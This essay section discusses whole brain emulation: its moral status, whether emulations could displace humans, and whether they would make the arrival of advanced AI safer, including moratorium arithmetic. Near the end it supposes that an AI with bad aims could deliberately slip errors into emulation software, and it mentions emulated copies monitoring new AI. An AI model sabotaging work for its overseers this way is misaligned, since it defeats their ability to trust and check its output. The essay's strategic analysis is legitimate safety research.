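*AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) argues that no software can be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Belrose, who used to study the inner workings of AI systems, once assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI could be a person. Belrose now argues that anyone can copy a program, reset it and run it again exactly as before, while a living thing organises itself, keeps learning and forgetting, and can never go back. Belrose allows that AI might wipe out humanity, settle other galaxies and last for billions of years, but says it would still have no moral value. The essay is about AI, but its argument also covers emulations,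 because they are software.

In a 2020 paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom argued that a being's moral status doesn't depend on what it is made of or on how it came to exist. Belrose rejects both principles. Against the first, Belrose points out that nobody builds bridges out of breadsticks, and against the second, that history distinguishes a real banknote from a perfect forgery.

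The breadstick example shows that a material must be able to do the job, but whether silicon can do a brain's job is disputed. The banknote is a better example, but its history matters because a legal agreement determines who may print money, and no such agreement determines who feels pain. An emulation would have a history in any case, since its memories and character came from someone who grew from an embryo.

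The claim about copying and resetting has a different problem. If doctors learned to restore a living brain to exactly the state it was in the day before, even people who had never undergone the procedure would become resettable. It would be very odd if they stopped being conscious because the procedure had been invented. Belrose could reply that brains would still organise themselves while programs follow instructions, and this is probably the stronger part of the essay. But neurons also follow physical laws, and Belrose would have to explain why following those laws allows for experience when carrying out a program doesn't.

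We couldn't find out whether emulations were conscious by asking them. An accurate copy of a conscious person would say that it was conscious whether it was or not, because the original would have said so. Chalmers expects that once people had friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, hardly anyone would doubt that such people were conscious, but that acceptance wouldn't show that they were. His argument makes it more likely than not that good emulations would have experiences, though it is hard to see what experiment could confirm this. Even someone who shares Hanson's values therefore has a practical reason to keep biological humans in existence, since replacing them might leave humanity with no conscious successors, and nobody could check.

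### Displacement by minds that share our values

Even if emulations are conscious and keep human values indefinitely, biological humans might still lose their place, because they could need far more resources to live a good life. In a passage that Belrose quotes, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of digital life in total. They say this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when resources were scarce.

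On current hardware, however, the 20,000 H100 chips that might run one emulation would draw about 14 megawatts at full power, as much energy as roughly 1,500 Americans use for all purposes. Emulations would have to become about 180,000 times more efficient to reach Shulman and Bostrom's ratio. Hanson's economy, in which emulations are cheap and number in the trillions, would need improvements of roughly that size anyway.

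Emulations might displace humans even if their values stayed the same. Suppose an emulated bookkeeper gives £1,000 a month to famine relief because she thinks a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's and wants her money to help as many people as it can. She then learns that the cost of feeding one human would also pay to restart 120 emulations who are in storage because they couldn't afford rent. She has known people like them, and she sends them the money instead. If most emulations reasoned this way and could vote, governments might gradually redirect taxes and land from humans to emulations.

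Belrose expects many would-be parents to choose digital children, who would be cheaper, easier to customise and immortal, at a time when birth rates are already falling in much of the world. If the law gave these children rights, they would soon outnumber everyone else without anyone seizing power, and each family might be happy with its choice.

But human values include more than impartial charity. People spend heavily on their grandparents, old buildings and rare birds, and they usually respect property even when someone else could make better use of it. Emulations that shared our values would have the same attachments, and every copy would remember growing up among biological humans. Engineers who tried to make emulations kinder by making them more impartial might weaken the loyalties that protected us.

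Sparing humans would also become easier as emulations multiplied. If each of eight billion people used as much energy as 120 emulations, humanity would use as much as 960 billion emulations. That would be almost half of all the energy used if there were one trillion emulations, but only about a tenth of 1 per cent if there were a thousand trillion, a share that a generous majority could easily give up. Humans would be in danger early on, when emulations were numerous enough to win a vote but humans still used a large share of the energy.

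## Whether emulations would make the arrival of advanced AI safer

Some people who fear that engineered AI could destroy humanity have looked to emulations more for help in preventing this than as successors to humanity. If a few trusted researchers were emulated, they could run as many copies at high speed and might work out how to give AI good aims before anyone built a dangerous AI. A bolder hope is to enhance one trusted emulation step by step into a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) that still cares about people.

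### Emulated researchers

In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon mentions an informal poll at a workshop linked to the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority of participants believed that emulations would make the arrival of AGI safer. One participant later recalled that Hanson and Yudkowsky hoped emulations would come first, and that the only people who disagreed were trying to build AGI themselves. The poll is weak evidence because it was informal and covered only one workshop, so the participants' reasons matter more than how many of them agreed.

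One reason emulations might be safer is that people already know a lot about human behavior, so they can prepare for emulations in ways they can't for an unfamiliar kind of mind. Salamon suggested that, before the technology existed, psychologists could help choose whom to copy and economists could design institutions that gave emulations good reasons to behave well.

Salamon and Shulman's 2011 conference talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, added that fast emulations could give a team more time to work on safety. Teams in an arms race are tempted to skip this work, but a team with a long lead has time to be careful. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a team with a similar lead had emulations that thought a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to think.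 At five times human speed, the highest practical speed in the 2026 estimate, they would have 20 years. Even 20 years would be very useful, but only if the team used them to work on safety rather than on more powerful AI.

Fast emulations would also find computers slow. Yudkowsky jokes that the IQ a person needs to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Salamon and Shulman pointed out that emulations would speed up along with the computers they ran on, so for them this decline would stop. Emulations would also have more time to think for each calculation a computer did, which Salamon thought would favour theory over brute force. If training an experimental AI took three months, researchers running at a thousand times human speed would experience a wait of 250 years, and even at five times human speed they would experience 15 months. They would therefore have good reason to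 work out the likely result beforehand.

Saved copies would also help, because a team could test the same person repeatedly from the same starting point. It could then give her copies narrow jobs in which they had proved reliable, such as monitoring a new AI. Salamon and Shulman acknowledged that moral objections might rule this out. They also didn't expect emulations to be a permanent alternative to AGI. Emulated engineers could design AGI faster than human ones, so AGI would follow unless someone permanently stopped the research.

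Careless people could have all of these advantages too. In an online discussion the following year, one participant argued that emulation would give reckless AI developers as much extra time as safety researchers, unless the safety researchers controlled most of the emulations. Another replied that whoever controlled most of the emulations would already be too powerful to have a strong reason to rush into building AGI. The first answered that people might rush anyway, out of stupidity. Both assumed that one group would get far ahead. If several groups had emulations at about the same time, they would all think faster but still be racing each other.

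### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom wrote that attempts to emulate a brain would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before they produced even a distorted, human-like mind. He considered brain-inspired AI less safe than either emulations or AI that engineers design from the ground up. It would be messier than engineered AI, so it would be harder to give it chosen aims, and it would lack the compassion that an emulation copies from a person.

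Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts this ranking and draws it as a J-shaped curve, plotting an AI's likely safety against its resemblance to a human brain. As the resemblance increases, safety falls at first, because more brain-like designs are messier. It then rises steeply once a design is close enough to a real brain to include human values. A project that aims for this degree of resemblance but stops early could therefore produce the least safe kind of AI.

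The left-hand end of the curve is probably lower than it looked in 2014. Engineered AI now consists mostly of trained networks, which are also messy, so brain-inspired AI would no longer be much messier. It might still be more dangerous, because developers have years of practice testing and correcting today's networks and would have to learn to handle a new design.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against nearly all research that aims at human emulation. Some parts of a brain are much harder to model than others, so researchers will have partial models long before they have a complete one. A partial model that captures nothing important about human intelligence leaves the project far from finished, while one that captures something important would be valuable to AI companies, which are better equipped than neuroscientists to exploit it. On this argument,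 solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would do harm, and most projects would end in that range.

The author considers several ways around this. A secret project could publish nothing until it had a complete emulation, but the work would need too many people for too many years to stay secret. Researchers could leave out the rules for learning, but the emulated person would then function for about a minute, which the author thinks would be roughly as useful as a language model. They could also use machine learning to fill in the parts of the brain they didn't understand. But training a part that works is easier than training one that works as a human's does, so each trained part would make the emulation less human. There is already demand for partial results. A company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core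 algorithm".

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* offers some reassurance from history. It classifies 20 major advances in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. Two owed a lot, the idea of a neural network and an early design for recognising images, and both date from before 1990. Five had a weak connection, and 13 had none. From this and from research budgets, the memo's author guesses that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress. Spending $100 million on emulation would add about 7 per cent to a year's relevant neuroscience, and so would bring advanced AI forward by

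0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

One critic of emulation research agrees that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience, but thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. That record comes from decades when nobody could emulate a worm, so it is weak evidence of what AI would borrow from a project close to emulating a person. The two views are compatible. The next $100 million of research spending might do almost no harm, while the last few years before a successful emulation could be dangerous, unless engineered AI were by then too advanced to gain anything from a partial brain model.

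Some brain research may also help with safety. A commenter on the essay agreed with its main point but defended mapping the brain's wiring. In the commenter's view, the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is fairly uniform, and small laboratories are already studying it. Innate drives, such as those behind loneliness and compassion, come from a few thousand specialised groups of neurons elsewhere. Scientists thoroughly describe about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate 3,000 would take 300 years. A wiring map would show which groups to study first, and the findings might help scientists give AI better motives without making it more intelligent.

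The essay's author was unsure whether a wiring map would be harmless. He or she also distrusted the general idea of accepting a little AI progress in exchange for a lot of safety, because people had done that before with bad results. The commenter replied that each case needs judging on its merits. That seems right for a wiring map, which leaves out most of what a brain needs to learn.

Eth instead proposes developing tiny probes that could record activity inside living neurons. He thinks an emulation would probably require them, while brain-inspired AI could be built without them, so they should help emulation more. The memo predicts that scans of dead tissue and experiments on neurons in dishes will be enough, which would make the probes less important. Eth supports speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first.

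### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom's other objection applies even if emulations arrive without by-products. A brain's design limits how capable an emulation can become, so engineered AI would eventually be more powerful. A world that developed emulations first would have to survive their arrival and then the arrival of AI. If AI came first and went well, it could make the later arrival of emulations safe, so humanity would face only one great danger.

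Let a be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, b the chance that the later arrival of AI does, and c the chance of catastrophe if AI comes first. Developing emulations first is safer if

(1 − a)(1 − b) > 1 − c

Suppose c is 20 per cent and a is 5 per cent. Then b must be below about 15.8 per cent, so emulations would have to reduce the danger from AI by about a fifth to make up for the danger they bring.

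Emulation passes this test much more easily for someone who is pessimistic about engineered AI. Participants in a 2011 workshop on AI strategy put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if engineered AI came first. If emulations again carried a 5 per cent risk of their own, they would only have to raise the chance of surviving AI from 14 to 14.7 per cent to break even. This explains why *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists pessimism about controlling AI among the reasons to promote emulation. 80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion, but isn't sure that speeding up emulation would be good overall.

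There are reasons to expect the arrival of AI to be less risky if emulations come first. If the world already contained many fast emulations, AI would be less of a jump. People might also find it easier to control a new mind if their own abilities were closer to its, and the leading emulation team might be far enough ahead to develop AI without interference. But *Superintelligence 27* also gives Bostrom's doubts. Knowing how people behave is little help in predicting an emulation that someone has altered. An emulation could be accurate enough to do a job but not accurate enough to keep its original's values. And if emulations slowed the change, society would have more time to respond, but so would rival powers, and Bostrom considers a world of many competing powers riskier.

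Eth replies that *a* would be small because billions of minds with human-level intelligence already exist and none has taken over the world. Brains are also hard to improve quickly, so people would probably have time to stop a dangerous emulation. He thinks *b* would be lower because the public would want to copy unusually clever and ethical people, and those emulations would work on AI safety. They could also give an AI far more examples of human judgement than living people could. He argues that if these emulations couldn't build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

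The comparison with billions of humans is too reassuring, because humans want different things and think at the same speed, while a clan of copies might share goals and think faster than everyone else. Eth himself points out that employers in Hanson's economy would choose whom to copy for profit, and that fierce competition could lead firms to drop safeguards as a luxury. An excellent safety team would lower b only if it could also stop less careful teams from building AI first.

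### Whether to speed up the research

Someone can think that emulations would be safer than engineered AI and still oppose trying to make them come first. The 2009 poll was about relative safety and the 2011 workshop was about whether to try to make emulations come first, which may be why their answers seem to conflict. The workshop participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology.

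The workshop's participants thought brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before emulation. Their deciding reason against pushing emulation forward, however, was that it would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and they thought having less time to prepare would lower the chance of a good outcome. The workshop's report admitted many shortcomings in how it had collected opinions, so its conclusion is closer to a considered hunch than to a finding. The same reasoning counts against hurrying engineered AI, as a Singularity Institute staff member agreed when a reader asked.

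Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which would also help people build brain-like AI. In their talk, Salamon and Shulman were most uncertain about which technology would benefit more from these advances.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. They thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The danger from faster computers hasn't grown much yet. If working emulation software appeared tomorrow, all the world's AI chips together could run only about 2,000 emulated people at human speed.

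Eckersley and Sandberg also worried about computer security. They argued that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can stop others from stealing processing time, but that easy theft could upset the balance between countries, since a government or a criminal group could run an army of copies on other people's machines. They tentatively recommended developing emulation openly, with free software, provided that the computers could be kept secure. That advice is hard to reconcile with the worry about partial brain models, because open research would give AI developers every partial result. They may have been right that openness makes emulations safer but wrong about its effect on AI as a whole.

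### If advanced AI comes first

By December 2026 it looked nearly settled that advanced AI would arrive before human emulations. AI was writing most of the leading AI companies' code and doing a growing share of their research, while nobody had yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was better if the two technologies were likely to arrive at about the same time. Human emulation is probably decades away at the present pace, so arriving together would now require either a very long halt in AI development or an AI that builds emulations itself.

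Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue. The 2026 memo estimates how long the main steps would take:

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Growing neurons in dishes and learning their update rules | 3 to 12 |
| Scanning a mouse brain, emulating it and checking its behaviour | 2 to 4 |
| Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2 to 4 |

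Each step mostly has to wait for the one before, so together they would take between 7 and 20 months. According to 80,000 Hours, one advantage of emulation is that scientists would copy simple animals first, which would warn everyone else of what was coming. On this schedule, a mouse emulation would give only a few months' warning of a human one.

Emulations that arrived a year after advanced AI could still be useful if they did something AI couldn't. According to the memo, they probably wouldn't. A hundred emulated safety researchers running at human speed would cost about $35 billion a year, far more than either living researchers or copies of a leading language model. If the public wanted humans to oversee AI, it could appoint living people and give them AI tools.

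Enhancing an emulation into a superintelligence looks even less practical. Everyone else would have to stop improving engineered AI, which would already be more capable and easier to improve. The enhancement might also fail. Common drugs can change someone's personality, and making an emulated person far more intelligent would be a much bigger intervention.

A more modest idea is to keep an emulation as an example of human values that researchers could study while deciding what an AI should aim for. The memo's objection is that researchers can learn most of this from surveys, experiments on living people and language models trained on human writing. Researchers would also want to know what a person would conclude after centuries of reflection, but that kind of behaviour would be the hardest to emulate accurately.

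Cost is a weaker objection here, because the work might need only a few emulations, at about $350 million each a year. Unlike in a survey, researchers could present a moral argument to an emulated woman, restore her to her state before she heard it, and then present the opposing argument first. If she reached the same view both times, they would have better evidence that it was really hers. The results would show only one volunteer's values, though, and emulating enough volunteers to represent humanity would again be expensive.

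In 2011, Salamon and Shulman briefly raised another possibility, that people could use a limited AI that they only partly control to create emulations, which would then help build more advanced AI. This now seems the most likely way for emulations to matter early on. People would have to trust the limited AI's work. They can interview an emulation for a week and still miss a small error in its update rules, and an AI with bad aims could introduce such an error deliberately.

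### What nine days might be worth

According to the memo, emulations would have their best chance of helping if governments agreed to ban further AI development soon after AI reached human level. AI could then help to build emulations, which could work on safety while the ban lasted. The memo's guess is that spending $100 million on emulation research today would bring emulations forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days, because AI would later redo most of the work.

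Nine days would matter only if the moratorium collapsed during them. Let h be the rate at which it tends to collapse, which stays the same every month. The chance that it lasts at least t months is then e^(−ht). Suppose emulations would take T months without the extra money and T − Δ months with it. The money makes the difference if the moratorium survives until month T − Δ but not until month T, and the chance of that is

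e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) = e^(−hT)(e^(hΔ) − 1)

When hΔ is small, e^(hΔ) − 1 is very close to hΔ, so the value of arriving Δ months sooner is approximately

hΔe^(−hT)

To find the largest value, differentiate with respect to h, which gives Δe^(−hT)(1 − hT). This is positive when h is below 1/T and negative when h is above it, so the value is greatest at h = 1/T. The average moratorium then lasts exactly as long as emulations take to build. With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, the greatest value is

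Δ/(eT) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 per cent

The benefit is smaller for moratoriums that are either weaker or stronger than this:

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that nine days make the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

If the emulations came nine days late, a strong moratorium would probably still be in force, while a weak one would probably have collapsed long before they were ready.

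Since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, the author uses 0.3 per cent. The author then assumes a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, a 10 per cent chance that politics would allow a moratorium in that case, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of an existential catastrophe if emulations arrived in time. Multiplying these together,

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

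so $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. The author thinks $10 million might be worth spending, since the first few grants would achieve the most, but that $1 billion would not.

The mathematics is firm, but the nine days, the 12 months, the rate of collapse and the last three figures are all guesses. Someone who thought emulations had a 50 per cent chance of being useful and a moratorium had a 50 per cent chance of happening would get an answer 25 times as large.

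The calculation also assumes that the moratorium begins after AI is already good enough to do most of the research. If governments stopped AI development earlier, human scientists would have to finish the job, and nothing would make today's work obsolete. If that took them 20 years and early funding saved one of those years, the greatest value would be 12/(2.718 × 240), or about 1.8 per cent, twice as high as before. But the moratorium would have to last about 20 years on average, and an early start on emulation would probably cost more than $100 million.

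The memo covers only the first years of advanced AI. It sets aside whether emulations would have moral status, whether they would create new dangers, and what they might contribute in the longer term. For example, they might take part in a long period of reflection on what humanity should do with its future, or serve as a standard for checking an AI's account of human values. If emulations have moral status, restarting the same emulated researcher thousands of times might wrong her even if it made AI safer. The longer-term uses are a weak reason to develop emulations quickly, because a civilisation that survived the arrival of AI could wait a few more decades for them.
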